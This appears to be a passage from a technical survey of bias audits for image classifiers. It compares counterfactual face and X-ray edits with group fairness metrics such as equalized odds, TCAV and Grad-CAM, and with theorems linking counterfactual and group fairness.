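To find a direction for heavy makeup, they used E to obtain codes for 800 CelebA photographs with that label and 800 without it, and fitted a linear classifier to most of these codes. Smiling faces were equally common in both sets, since otherwise the makeup direction might have included smiling. The attribute vector d has length 1 and is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A CAV is computed the same way, but from the activations of the network under audit. Because d lies in the generator's latent space, adding it to a code produces a new picture, which people can inspect.

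The sensitivity of the score f is the average change over random codes:

S_f(d) = mean of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))].

For labels, Denton and colleagues counted changes in each direction separately:

S_y^{0→1}(d) = share of "not smiling" faces that become "smiling" after the edit,

S_y^{1→0}(d) = share of "smiling" faces that become "not smiling".

The table sets these shares beside the detector's error rates on real CelebA photographs without and with each attribute.

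| Edit | Smiling to not smiling | Not smiling to smiling | False smiles (without, with) | Missed smiles (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% | 12.3%, 19.0% | 9.8%, 4.1% |
| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 12.1%, 17.5% | 11.3%, 4.2% |
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 14.7%, 10.5% | 6.7%, 13.0% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% | 14.7%, 12.0% | 6.8%, 8.1% |
| Make younger | 7.0% | 2.6% | 17.7%, 13.4% | 8.2%, 6.5% |

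For makeup and facial hair, the results from edited images match the error rates on real faces. Adding makeup makes the detector more likely to predict "smiling", and on real faces with makeup it reports more false smiles and misses fewer real ones. Facial hair has the opposite effect. Overall accuracy hardly reveals this, since it is 88.7% on faces without heavy makeup and 90.2% on faces with it.

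The results for age are less consistent. The detector misses fewer smiles in photographs of younger people than in photographs of older people. But when editing a face to look younger changed the detector's output, it usually changed from smiling to not smiling, which suggests the opposite pattern. Photographs of younger and older people differ in many ways that could affect the error rates, and the edit may also have changed something besides age.

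The percentages do not rank the biases, because a step of length 1 might add a lot of lipstick but only a little youth, and Denton and colleagues found that the score changes roughly in proportion to the step's length. Comparing attributes fairly would require people to rate how much each edit visibly changed the face.

The edits also changed correlated features. Moving along the makeup direction sometimes removed a beard or altered the hair, so beard removal may account for part of the 12.4%. The direction for high cheekbones changed the shape of the mouth, which a smile detector should respond to, so it couldn't be used to measure bias. For most other directions, Denton and colleagues saw no change in expression, but they checked this by eye and left a large test with human raters to later work.

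### Matched faces rated by people

Balakrishnan and colleagues designed an audit that doesn't assume the edits work as intended. They asked people to rate 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs from Flickr, and fitted linear models to the ratings to find a direction n for each attribute. The directions overlapped, and shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore removed the part of each direction that it shared with the others. With two attributes, the corrected direction for hair is

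v_hair = n_hair − [(n_hair · n_gender) / (n_gender · n_gender)] n_gender.

If n_gender = (1, 0) and n_hair = (0.6, 0.8), then v_hair = (0, 0.8). A step along v_hair leaves the linear model's gender score unchanged, although the picture may change in ways a linear model can't capture.

The researchers then generated 1,000 grids of eight matched faces, which they call transects. Each grid contains every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People rated every face for these attributes and also for age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and whether the picture looked fake. The study's approximately 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. Removing fake-looking faces, ambiguous ones, and children and teenagers left 5,335 faces.

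They used these to audit two networks that label faces as male or female, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a more balanced collection. An error was a disagreement with the human raters, whatever the generator was supposed to produce. To separate the attributes, they fitted a logistic regression:

log[P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = β₀ + Σ βⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if raters saw attribute j in the face and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error when attribute j is present and the other attributes stay the same. It has a causal meaning only if the regression includes every relevant attribute and leaves out any that attribute j itself affects.

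On a copy of the Gender Shades portraits, both networks did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. From an ordinary audit, one would therefore conclude that a combination of gender and skin tone caused the errors. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. Gender still had an effect, as did facial hair, makeup, hair length and age, and women with short hair were especially likely to be misclassified.

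Hair length can explain the disagreement, because very few of the lighter-skinned women in the portraits had short hair. For example, a network might mislabel 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the darker-skinned women and 20% of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, the two groups' error rates would be 17% and 8%. The gap would disappear if both groups had the same mix of hair lengths.

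The two audits would lead a developer to collect different data. Results on the portraits suggest adding darker-skinned women to the training set. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

The finding about skin tone is less secure than the one about hair. Edits that turned a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which the raters had not recorded. Earrings could have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin tone. Edits that lengthened a man's hair often added a beard, which probably hid errors that long hair would have caused, but the raters had recorded beards, so the regression could adjust for them. The experiment also tested two research networks, not the products in Gender Shades, and the gap between groups on the portraits was real, whatever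 caused it.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to face verification, where a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. They started with 100 faces, made versions with two genders and three racial appearances, then varied pose, lighting, age and expression to produce 48,000 pairs. Generated faces have no true identity, so nine raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the middle five judgements. They collected 555,000 human judgements, including ratings of single faces.

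All three networks that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on white faces, and one did much worse on Black women when the pose changed. However, the edits relied on race and gender labels from an automatic classifier, so its mistakes could have affected the edited images. Liang and colleagues also could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to recognise faces from their own group more easily.

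### Pale skin and attractiveness

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma add a causal graph, so that changing one attribute also changes whatever it causes. An encoder E first infers a code from the image x and its attributes a. The auditor then sets the chosen attribute to a new value, and the equations of the graph update its effects, which gives a new set of attributes a_c. The generator produces the counterfactual image

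x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).

The method requires the auditor to know the graph, and it estimates the equations from data.

Dash and colleagues compare x_c with a reconstruction of the original, x_r = G(E(x, a), a), and not with the photograph itself. Both pictures come from the generator, which avoids a likely source of error in Goyal and colleagues' encoder-decoder estimate. From the classifier's labels for x_r (before the edit) and x_c (after it), they compute

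bias = (share of faces labelled 0 before and 1 after) − (share labelled 1 before and 0 after).

It runs from −1 to 1. For Denton and colleagues' makeup edit, it would be 0.5 × 0.124 − 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.054 if the detector labelled half of the unedited faces as smiling.

The measure was applied to a network that labels CelebA faces as attractive or not. The experiment used 10,000 test images and skipped faces that already had the attribute.

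| Change to the picture | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
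| Mirrored picture | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |

(The paper's text reverses the direction for blond hair with pale skin, but only the direction shown here fits the other figures.)

Brightening the whole picture changed more labels than any other edit, but equally often in both directions. A network can therefore have a high share of changed labels because it is fragile, even if it has no consistent preference. The brightness result also makes it unlikely that the network simply favours lighter pictures. Changing hair colour and adding pale skin produced a bias 0.09 to 0.14 higher than changing hair colour alone. Some of this increase could come from other features, such as makeup, if the generator had learned to associate them with pale skin.

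Error rates might not reveal such a preference. The "attractive" label in CelebA reflects the opinions of the people who labelled the images. If they favoured pale faces, a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would satisfy equalized odds. The counterfactual test doesn't use these labels, so it can detect a bias that the network learned from them.

Dash and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty on the difference between its outputs for x_r and x_c. For black hair with pale skin, the bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. The same generator produced the pictures for retraining and for measurement, so the drop in bias is only weak evidence about how the network treats real people with pale skin.

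### Diffusion models and written instructions

Many newer audits use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. Some of these models accept written instructions, so an auditor can ask for an older face without first finding a direction for age. Jung and colleagues used one of these, InstructPix2Pix, to change the apparent sex of faces. After people filtered the results, 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild remained.

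*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and Havaei, 2025) adapts Stable Diffusion to add or remove medical devices and signs of disease in chest X-rays according to a text description. Classifiers often use devices as a shortcut, because patients who have one are more likely to be ill. Removing the device from an X-ray and running the disease classifier again would directly test whether the classifier relies on the device.

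Editing an image with a written instruction can change features that the instruction doesn't mention. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a generator that associated an enlarged heart with pacemakers, although its training labels mentioned only "support devices". If an instruction to remove the heart enlargement also removed the pacemaker, an auditor could conclude that a classifier was responding to the heart when it was relying on the pacemaker.

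One remedy is to restrict where the image can change. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) presents InstructX2X, which keeps its edits within a region of interest. This should leave a pacemaker unchanged when the edit targets another part of the chest. But it can't help with attributes that affect the whole image, and Xing and colleagues point out that masks are unsuitable for changing age or X-ray view.

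Xing and colleagues use three checks on such edits. If the auditor changes nothing, the generator should return the same image. Changing an attribute and then changing it back should restore the original. Separate classifiers should detect the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of all the others. After a change of view, these classifiers identified the new view in 99.6% of images from their model and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. For a hierarchical VAE, an older type of generator, the figures were 97.6% and 73.4%. Unless the checking classifiers were badly wrong, many of the VAE's edits altered signs of sex as well as the view. An auditor using those images could mistake a classifier's reliance on sex for reliance on the view.

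### Comparing edited images with real ones

An edit can pass all of these checks and still affect a classifier differently from a real change. To test for this, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from a single group, such as male patients or one type of scanner. They then measured how performance changed on test images edited to look like they came from the other group, and on real images from that group with the same mix of diagnoses and ages. A similar experiment used mammograms, with breast density as the label. The generator was a hierarchical VAE trained on images from both groups but without the diagnoses.

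For comparison, they also made simple changes to the test images, such as raising the contrast or blurring them.

| Change of group | Correlation with real change, generated edits | Same, best simple change | Edits predict the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
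| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The generated edits clearly predicted real performance better than the simple changes did, but the correlation of 0.93 is limited evidence of their accuracy. Performance fell on images from one type of scanner and rose on images from the other, so a method that got only these two directions right could also have a high correlation. Kendall's rank correlation, which measures only how well the edits ordered the results, was 0.49.

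The edits were less reliable for estimating the size of a change in performance. On mammograms they underestimated the loss, and for one of the three scanners all five simple changes came closer to the true value. Stammel and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing models, not for predicting exactly how well a model will perform in a new hospital.

Agreement with real images also doesn't show that a generator isolates one attribute. Suppose the patients at the hospital with the other scanner are more seriously ill. A generator that added signs of serious illness whenever it changed the scanner would predict a classifier's performance at that hospital better than one that changed only the scanner, but it would be worse for measuring how much the classifier relies on the scanner.

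### Edits that begin with the prediction

The audits above change an attribute in an image and observe the classifier's prediction. Other methods choose a prediction that differs from the original one and search for a small change to the image that produces it. Researchers also call these images counterfactual, although they are used to answer a different question.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, change the pixels in many small steps. Leaving out a limit on the total change, each step is

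x ← x − α sign(∇[L(f(x), y′) + L_S]),

where y′ is the desired label, L is the classifier's loss for that label and L_S is a penalty for changing spurious factors. A diffusion model filters out noise that would mislead the classifier without meaning anything to a person.

The penalty is counterproductive in a bias audit. If a smile detector relies on makeup, a search that avoids changing makeup is unlikely to reveal that reliance. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation.

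Ordinary edits to an image can change clothing or background along with the intended attribute. To avoid this, Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, uses adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes that mislead a network but that people hardly notice. In Shukla's attribute-specific version, the changes target an attribute such as gender and leave the visible scene alone. Shukla uses these images mainly to retrain networks. A network's response to them would be hard to interpret as a measure of its reliance on the attribute, because the person in the picture looks the same as before.

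Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator at all. They argue that a generator explains one black box with another, so an auditor can't tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or the generator. Their alternative takes a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. Another program identifies the pixels responsible for the "diseased" label. The method then moves the values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes.

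On brain scans, this worked for 85% of images within a fairly small perceptual distance of 0.25. On skin photographs, it worked for 67% within a larger distance of 0.48. A GAN also changed most of the labels for brain scans, but it altered each scan so much that the pixel-by-pixel distance from the original was greater than that between 99% of pairs of different scans. The GAN's images also looked unusually alike, which suggests that it had learned to produce much the same image every time.

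This is good evidence against using those GAN images to explain individual decisions, but it doesn't provide a replacement for attribute edits. A patch of altered pixels shows that a classifier's output is easy to change, but not whether the classifier relies on the patient's age or sex.

### Can an edit change someone's race or gender?

Some scholars reject the idea of switching race or gender even in principle. Denton and colleagues cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, among others, for the argument that counterfactual tests misunderstand how race works. Unlike glasses, which a person can put on or take off, race and gender are social categories that depend partly on how other people see and treat someone. On this view, no picture shows "the same person, but of another race", because there is no person separate from their race who would stay the same. An auditor must decide whether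 to change hair, clothing and facial structure too, and any decision relies on a theory of what race is.

Denton and colleagues reply that they edit only visible characteristics. A beard correlates with gender, but it doesn't make someone a man and not all men have one, so an auditor can measure a beard's effect without a theory of gender. This is partly why they refused to edit the "Male" label. They argue that such an edit would only change a set of features that CelebA's labels associate with men.

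The reply is correct within limits, because a classifier receives only pixels and so can respond only to visible signs. Hiring experiments use the same logic. Shukla describes one in which university staff favoured an application from "John" over an otherwise identical one from "Jennifer". The researchers changed only the name, not anyone's gender, and could still conclude that the name affected the staff's preference.

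Other researchers define the attribute by how it appears. Balakrishnan and colleagues define the gender of a generated face as the gender a casual observer reports seeing. Xing and colleagues describe a change of sex as a question about how an X-ray would look, not as something that could be done to a patient. These definitions avoid claims about a person's identity, but they make the result depend on the raters or the training data.

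When an auditor edits single traits, the separate effects of makeup, beards and hair do not add up to the effect of gender, because the edits overlap and a network may respond to combinations of traits. The auditor also has to think of the right traits to edit. A doctor-nurse classifier that relied on jaw shape could pass every test of makeup, beards and hair length and still treat men and women differently.

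## Where the measures disagree about the same model

To find out when and why measures of bias disagree, several researchers have applied a group metric and another measure to the same classifiers.

### Five doctor-nurse classifiers

Tong and Kagal collected photographs of doctors and nurses from Google's image search, with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and trained five classifiers, each on a different selection of the photographs. Across the five selections, men made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the doctors, and women made up the same share of the nurses. All five classifiers used AlexNet, an older image network already trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers retrained only its later layers.

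For each classifier, they averaged the accuracy gap between men and women over the two jobs:

½ (|accuracy on male doctors − accuracy on female doctors| + |accuracy on male nurses − accuracy on female nurses|).

The classifier trained on male doctors and female nurses recognised 81.0% of male doctors but 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but 57.0% of male nurses, an average gap of 19.4 points. The classifier trained on female doctors and male nurses had the highest accuracy of the five, 86.0%, on test photographs as skewed as its training data, but its accuracy was only 73.0% when all four groups counted equally.

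Tong and Kagal compared the accuracy gap with measures based on two explanation methods, TCAV and Grad-CAM. For TCAV, they took the absolute difference between the scores for "man" and "woman" and averaged it over the two classes. Grad-CAM produces a heat map by summing the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score. They inspected 200 heat maps per classifier, 50 for each combination of job and gender. They counted a map as biased if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender, so a hijab counted but a surgical cap did not. They then computed the share of maps that were biased, the share that were biased and came with a wrong prediction, and the difference between men and women in how often the prediction was wrong when the map was biased.

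| Men among the training doctors | Accuracy gap | TCAV difference | Biased map and wrong label | Biased map | Error gap among biased maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 59.6 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 39.3 |
| Rank correlation with the accuracy gap | | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

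(The paper gives 2.0 for the balanced classifier, but its accuracies for the four groups give 4.0. With that value, the rank correlations fall to 0.20, 0.60, −0.05 and 0.80.)

A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the classifiers in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. With only five classifiers, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.5 22.5% of the time, and at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, so these correlations can't establish which explanation measure is best. The sizes of the measured differences are more informative. The classifier trained with 75% male doctors had a larger TCAV difference than the one trained with no male doctors, although its accuracy gap was a seventh as large.

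The Grad-CAM measure with the highest correlation is the least independent of the accuracy gap, because it is itself a gap in error rates. It also requires the gender and job labels that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary, and each of its rates is based on only 6 to 13 heat maps. The share of biased maps needs no labels, but it varied only from 16% to 20%, with a standard error of almost three points for each classifier. The balanced classifier had 32 biased maps out of 200, and the two most skewed classifiers had 38 each. An auditor without a balanced version of the classifier for comparison could not tell whether 38 was high.

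*Grad-CAM* presents its doctor-nurse example as evidence that heat maps help people to detect and remove bias, but examining one strongly skewed classifier is easier than ranking five classifiers. Tong (2020), in *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations*, a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that the explanations helped to detect bias in most scenarios but were noisy and gave poor estimates of its degree. They were less useful when there were several biases at once. When Tong and Kagal trained a basketball-volleyball classifier on data skewed by both gender and jersey colour, most of the heat maps highlighted jerseys and shorts, and the effect of gender was hard to estimate.

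### Why a concept can raise a score without changing the decision

Averaging absolute differences hides a stranger result in the TCAV scores. The next table gives every comparison as men minus women, in percentage points, so a positive number means a higher value for men.

| Men among the training doctors | Doctors: accuracy | Doctors: TCAV | Nurses: accuracy | Nurses: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
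| 100% | +18.2 | +46 | −20.5 | +42 |
| 75% | +4.9 | +39 | −2.5 | +36 |
| 50% | −2.8 | +7 | +5.2 | +6 |
| 25% | −6.1 | −33 | +12.3 | −32 |
| 0% | −19.3 | −32 | +32.4 | −37 |

TCAV and accuracy favour the same gender in four of the five classifiers for doctors, but opposite genders in four of the five for nurses. When all the nurses in the training data were women, the concept "man" raised the nurse score for 98% of nurse photographs and "woman" for 56%, yet the classifier recognised female nurses far more often than male ones. An auditor who looked only at the TCAV scores for nurses would have concluded that the classifier associated nursing with men.

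The measures may disagree because a concept can raise both class scores. The network chooses the class with the higher score, so only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose a photograph has a doctor score of 3 and a nurse score of 1, which the network converts into an 88% probability of "doctor". If a step towards "man" raises both scores by 0.5, the probability stays at 88%. If this happens in every photograph, "man" has a TCAV score of 100% for both classes and no effect on any decision. If the step raises the doctor score by 0.6 and the nurse score by 0.5, the probability rises to 89%, and the label changes only for photographs already very close to the boundary.

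Tong and Kagal also point out that a photograph can have a positive sensitivity to a concept even when that concept is not why it received its label. An auditor could avoid part of the problem by measuring the sensitivity of the difference between the doctor and nurse scores, but this would still not measure the size of the effect.

The concepts may also have been faulty. Tong and Kagal report using relative CAVs, with the opposite gender as comparison images. The scores for "man" and "woman" should then add up to about 100%, but they add up to between 149% and 174%, which would be possible with random comparison images. The gender images also showed mostly white people, and the researchers believe this mixed race with gender and so raised the scores for volleyball players.

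### Editing sex and comparing the groups

Disagreement also arises when the second measure uses edited images instead of gradients. Jung and colleagues, who presented their study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 before the version posted in 2026, define counterfactual disparity as the share of images whose predicted label changes when someone edits the person's sex:

counterfactual disparity = P(Ŷ for the edited image ≠ Ŷ for the original).

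They note that this is the same as the "switch rate" that Pinto et al. (2024) proposed in *The Matrix Reloaded*. Pinto et al. recommend using such metrics alongside group metrics.

Jung and colleagues built two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, from photographs in CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They edited the photographs using InstructPix2Pix, with instructions such as "turn the woman into a man", to produce 720 pairs of images from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five annotators checked each pair against a list of ten features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge, hairline and makeup. The test sets include only the pairs that at least three annotators accepted, 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The annotators rejected 80% of the edits to men in CelebA and 57% of the edits to women, so the remaining men may be unusually easy to edit.

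Five other people checked the accepted pairs. They judged that sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8% on average. The errors matter because the CelebA classifiers detect blond hair and the LFW classifiers detect smiles, so if an edit removes a smile, an LFW classifier should change its label.

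The researchers measured counterfactual disparity on these pairs and equalized odds disparity on the original test sets. Besides ordinary training, they tested counterfactual pairing, which penalises any difference between a network's outputs for an image and its edited version, and MFD, which penalises differences between the groups' features. The last row of the table shows results for their own method. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

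| Training method | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: counterfactual disparity | CelebA: equalized odds disparity | LFW: counterfactual disparity | LFW: equalized odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| MFD | 94.4 | 4.61 | 19.00 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.1 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

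Counterfactual pairing reduced the disparity under the edits on CelebA by three quarters, while the equalized odds disparity rose by almost four points. The researchers trained each model four times from different random starting points, and the ordinary model's equalized odds disparity had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the rise is not well established, although the fall is. It is safer to conclude that making the network much less responsive to the edits did not reduce the gap between men and women.

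MFD had the opposite effect on LFW, where it removed most of the group gap but few of the label changes. On CelebA, MFD more than halved counterfactual disparity, although Jung and colleagues say that methods designed for group fairness barely affect it. Improving one measure can therefore improve the other, depending on the data.

The measures may disagree partly because they use different images. Jung and colleagues chose the pairs for editing so that all four combinations of sex and hair colour were equally common, and counterfactual disparity averages over whichever pairs remain. By contrast, the equalized odds disparity on CelebA depends heavily on the 180 blond men in the original test set.

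### A bound on the group gap

Jung and colleagues explain the disagreement with a causal graph. In the graph, the label Y (blond or not), sex A and another attribute G, such as hair length, affect separate parts of the image, X_Y, X_A and X_G respectively. Hair length is correlated with sex, but the graph has no arrow from A to G because Jung and colleagues use "sex" to mean visible physical traits. Having a beard, for example, doesn't shorten the hair on someone's head. Editing sex therefore changes X_A but not X_G.

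They call a classifier counterfactually fair if no such edit changes its prediction. For such a classifier, they prove that

|P(Ŷ=y′ | A=0, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=y′ | A=1, Y=y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y=y) × max |P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|,

where the sum covers the possible values of X_Y and the maximum covers pairs of values of X_G. The left side is the equalized odds gap for one label. The right side is the largest effect that hair length could have on the prediction, averaged over people with that label. The proof uses the fact that the prediction can depend only on X_Y and X_G. Once the true label is known, X_Y has the same distribution for both sexes, so any gap must come from X_G.

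The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. If the classifier does not use hair length, the gap must be zero, but one that uses it may have a large gap or none. The result also depends on the assumption about X_Y. If blond men in CelebA tended to have darker hair than blond women, a classifier could use neither sex nor hair length and still miss more of the men.

### Two classifiers that divide the measures

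A hypothetical doctor-nurse classifier shows that a model can have a large group gap even when its counterfactual disparity is zero. It labels everyone with short hair "doctor" and everyone with long hair "nurse". In both jobs, 90% of the men and 20% of the women have short hair. Editing the face but not the hair never changes a label, so the counterfactual disparity is zero. Yet the classifier correctly labels 90% of the male doctors and only 20% of the female doctors, a gap of 70 points. The theorem's upper limit is 100 points, because changing hair length always changes the label.

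The reverse can happen if a classifier uses sex to offset another feature. Suppose a classifier scores each person's clothing, then subtracts 10 points for long hair and adds 10 points for a female face. In the audit set, every woman has long hair and every man has short hair, so the two adjustments cancel and everyone's final score is their clothing score. For both sexes, doctors' clothing scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100 and nurses' from 0 to 60, and the classifier outputs "doctor" at 50 or more. It correctly labels 83% of the doctors and mislabels 17% of the nurses among both women and men, so equalized odds holds exactly.

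Editing a woman's face to look male, while keeping her long hair, lowers her total by 10 points, so her label changes if her clothing score was between 50 and 60. The opposite edit raises a man's total by 10 points, so his label changes if his clothing score was between 40 and 50. Each edit changes the label for one person in six, so the counterfactual disparity is 17%. The audit set also hides a real problem, which is that a man with long hair would lose 10 points with nothing to offset them.

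Both results depend on the edit leaving hair length unchanged. If the edit also gave women short hair and men long hair, the classifier that uses only hair length would fail and the one that uses sex to offset hair length would pass, so the two measures would agree about both classifiers. An auditor who reports a counterfactual disparity therefore needs to state which features the edit was meant to change.

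### When the two notions coincide

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group metric under certain conditions, and that which metric it is equivalent to depends on how the data came about. In the doctor-nurse example, suppose gender and job are unrelated among hospital staff, but the search engine favours photographs of male doctors and female nurses. Gender and job together then determine which photographs enter the dataset, which Anthis and Veitch call selection on the label. In this case, a classifier is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies equalized odds.

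If the photographs are representative but annotators mistake some female doctors for nurses, the equivalent metric is demographic parity. If gender and the features that determine the label both affect which photographs enter the dataset, the equivalent metric is calibration, which requires a given prediction to be correct equally often for both groups. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) had already argued that the consequences of counterfactual invariance depend on the causal structure, in particular on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

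Anthis and Veitch checked their result on income data, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each of the three distortions. With selection on the label, their counterfactually fair model had a difference of 0.002 in equalized odds, 0.132 in demographic parity and 0.223 in calibration. An auditor using demographic parity or calibration would have reported bias in a model that was counterfactually fair by construction.

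The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel exactly, and that nothing causes both the protected attribute and the other variables. It also assumes that the link between attribute and label is "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, only features the attribute does not affect carry information about the label. The classifier that offsets hair with sex violates faithfulness. The one that uses only hair length violates the condition for equalized odds, because hair length is connected to sex by a path that doesn't pass through the job.

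Jung and colleagues argue that such connections are much more common in images than in tables of data. A table records someone's sex as a fixed fact that other variables don't cause, whereas the sex visible in a photograph is a collection of physical signs that often occur with hairstyles and accessories.

Researchers have also disagreed about how closely the two notions are related in general. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gave conditions under which counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that counterfactually fair algorithms always satisfy parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair.

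Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the claim of equivalence. A counterfactually fair predictor can lack parity if it uses something that the protected attribute doesn't cause but that is correlated with it, as hair length is in Jung and colleagues' graph. For the other direction, Silva constructs a predictor that compares each person with their own group:

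Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where X is a normally distributed feature and μ_A and σ_A are its mean and standard deviation in group A. If X is hair length, a woman whose hair is one standard deviation longer than the average woman's scores 1, and so does a man whose hair is one standard deviation longer than the average man's. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, so parity holds. But would that woman also have had longer hair than most men if she had been a man? If so, her score might stay at 1. If the two lengths were unrelated, it could be anything. Nobody can observe both lengths for one person, so no amount of data settles whether the predictor is counterfactually fair.

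Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, describe how wide the uncertainty can be. In their simplest example, an attribute with no causes in common with the prediction affects a yes-or-no output. If both groups receive the positive label at the same rate r, the share of people whose label would change with the attribute can lie anywhere from 0 to

2 × min(r, 1 − r).

Suppose a classifier labels the same fraction r of people "doctor" whether they are shown as men or as women. If r = 0.5, switching the gender shown could change nobody's label or everybody's. It would change everybody's if half of the people were labeled "doctor" only as men and the other half only as women. If r = 0.1, at most 20% of the labels could change.

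Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models with the required independences, those with exact counterfactual invariance form a set of measure zero. An arbitrary model that passes the group test will therefore almost never pass the counterfactual one exactly. This is less discouraging for trained classifiers because they are not arbitrary, and methods such as counterfactual pairing push them towards invariance. An auditor can also check whether editing a photograph changes the classifier's label, but nobody can verify whether the edited photograph shows what the person would have looked like.

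### Reducing both disparities

Jung and colleagues suspected that counterfactual pairing had made their classifiers rely more on hair length, because a network that can no longer use one easy feature may depend more on another. To test this, they lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs by painting over it and using a diffusion model to fill in the details. The label changed for 15.3% of the images with the ordinary classifier and for 20.4% after counterfactual pairing. This difference is in the direction they predicted, but it is only about eight photographs.

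An experiment with artificial distortions supports the same explanation. The researchers divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, into two classes. They used added noise in place of sex and a change in contrast in place of hair length. Counterfactual pairing kept the counterfactual disparity low throughout, but as the correlation between noise and contrast grew, the classifier relied more on contrast and the group gap increased.

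Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, begins with an ordinary classifier as a teacher. For image i, let t_i be the average of the teacher's internal features for the original and the edited version. A new classifier learns to match this average for both versions by minimising

(1/2N) Σ (‖f(x_i) − t_i‖² + ‖f(x_i′) − t_i‖²),

along with its usual loss and, optionally, the pairing penalty. The shared target discourages it from responding to sex, and copying the teacher is meant to stop it from compensating with hair length.

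On CelebA, the method reduced the equalized odds disparity from 47.1 to 13.2 points and the counterfactual disparity from 10.3% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Both disparities also fell on LFW, where label changes after hair edits fell to 10.9%. When the teacher was a classifier trained with counterfactual pairing, the equalized odds disparity on CelebA was 34.5 points instead of 13.2, as one would expect if students copy a teacher's reliance on hair.

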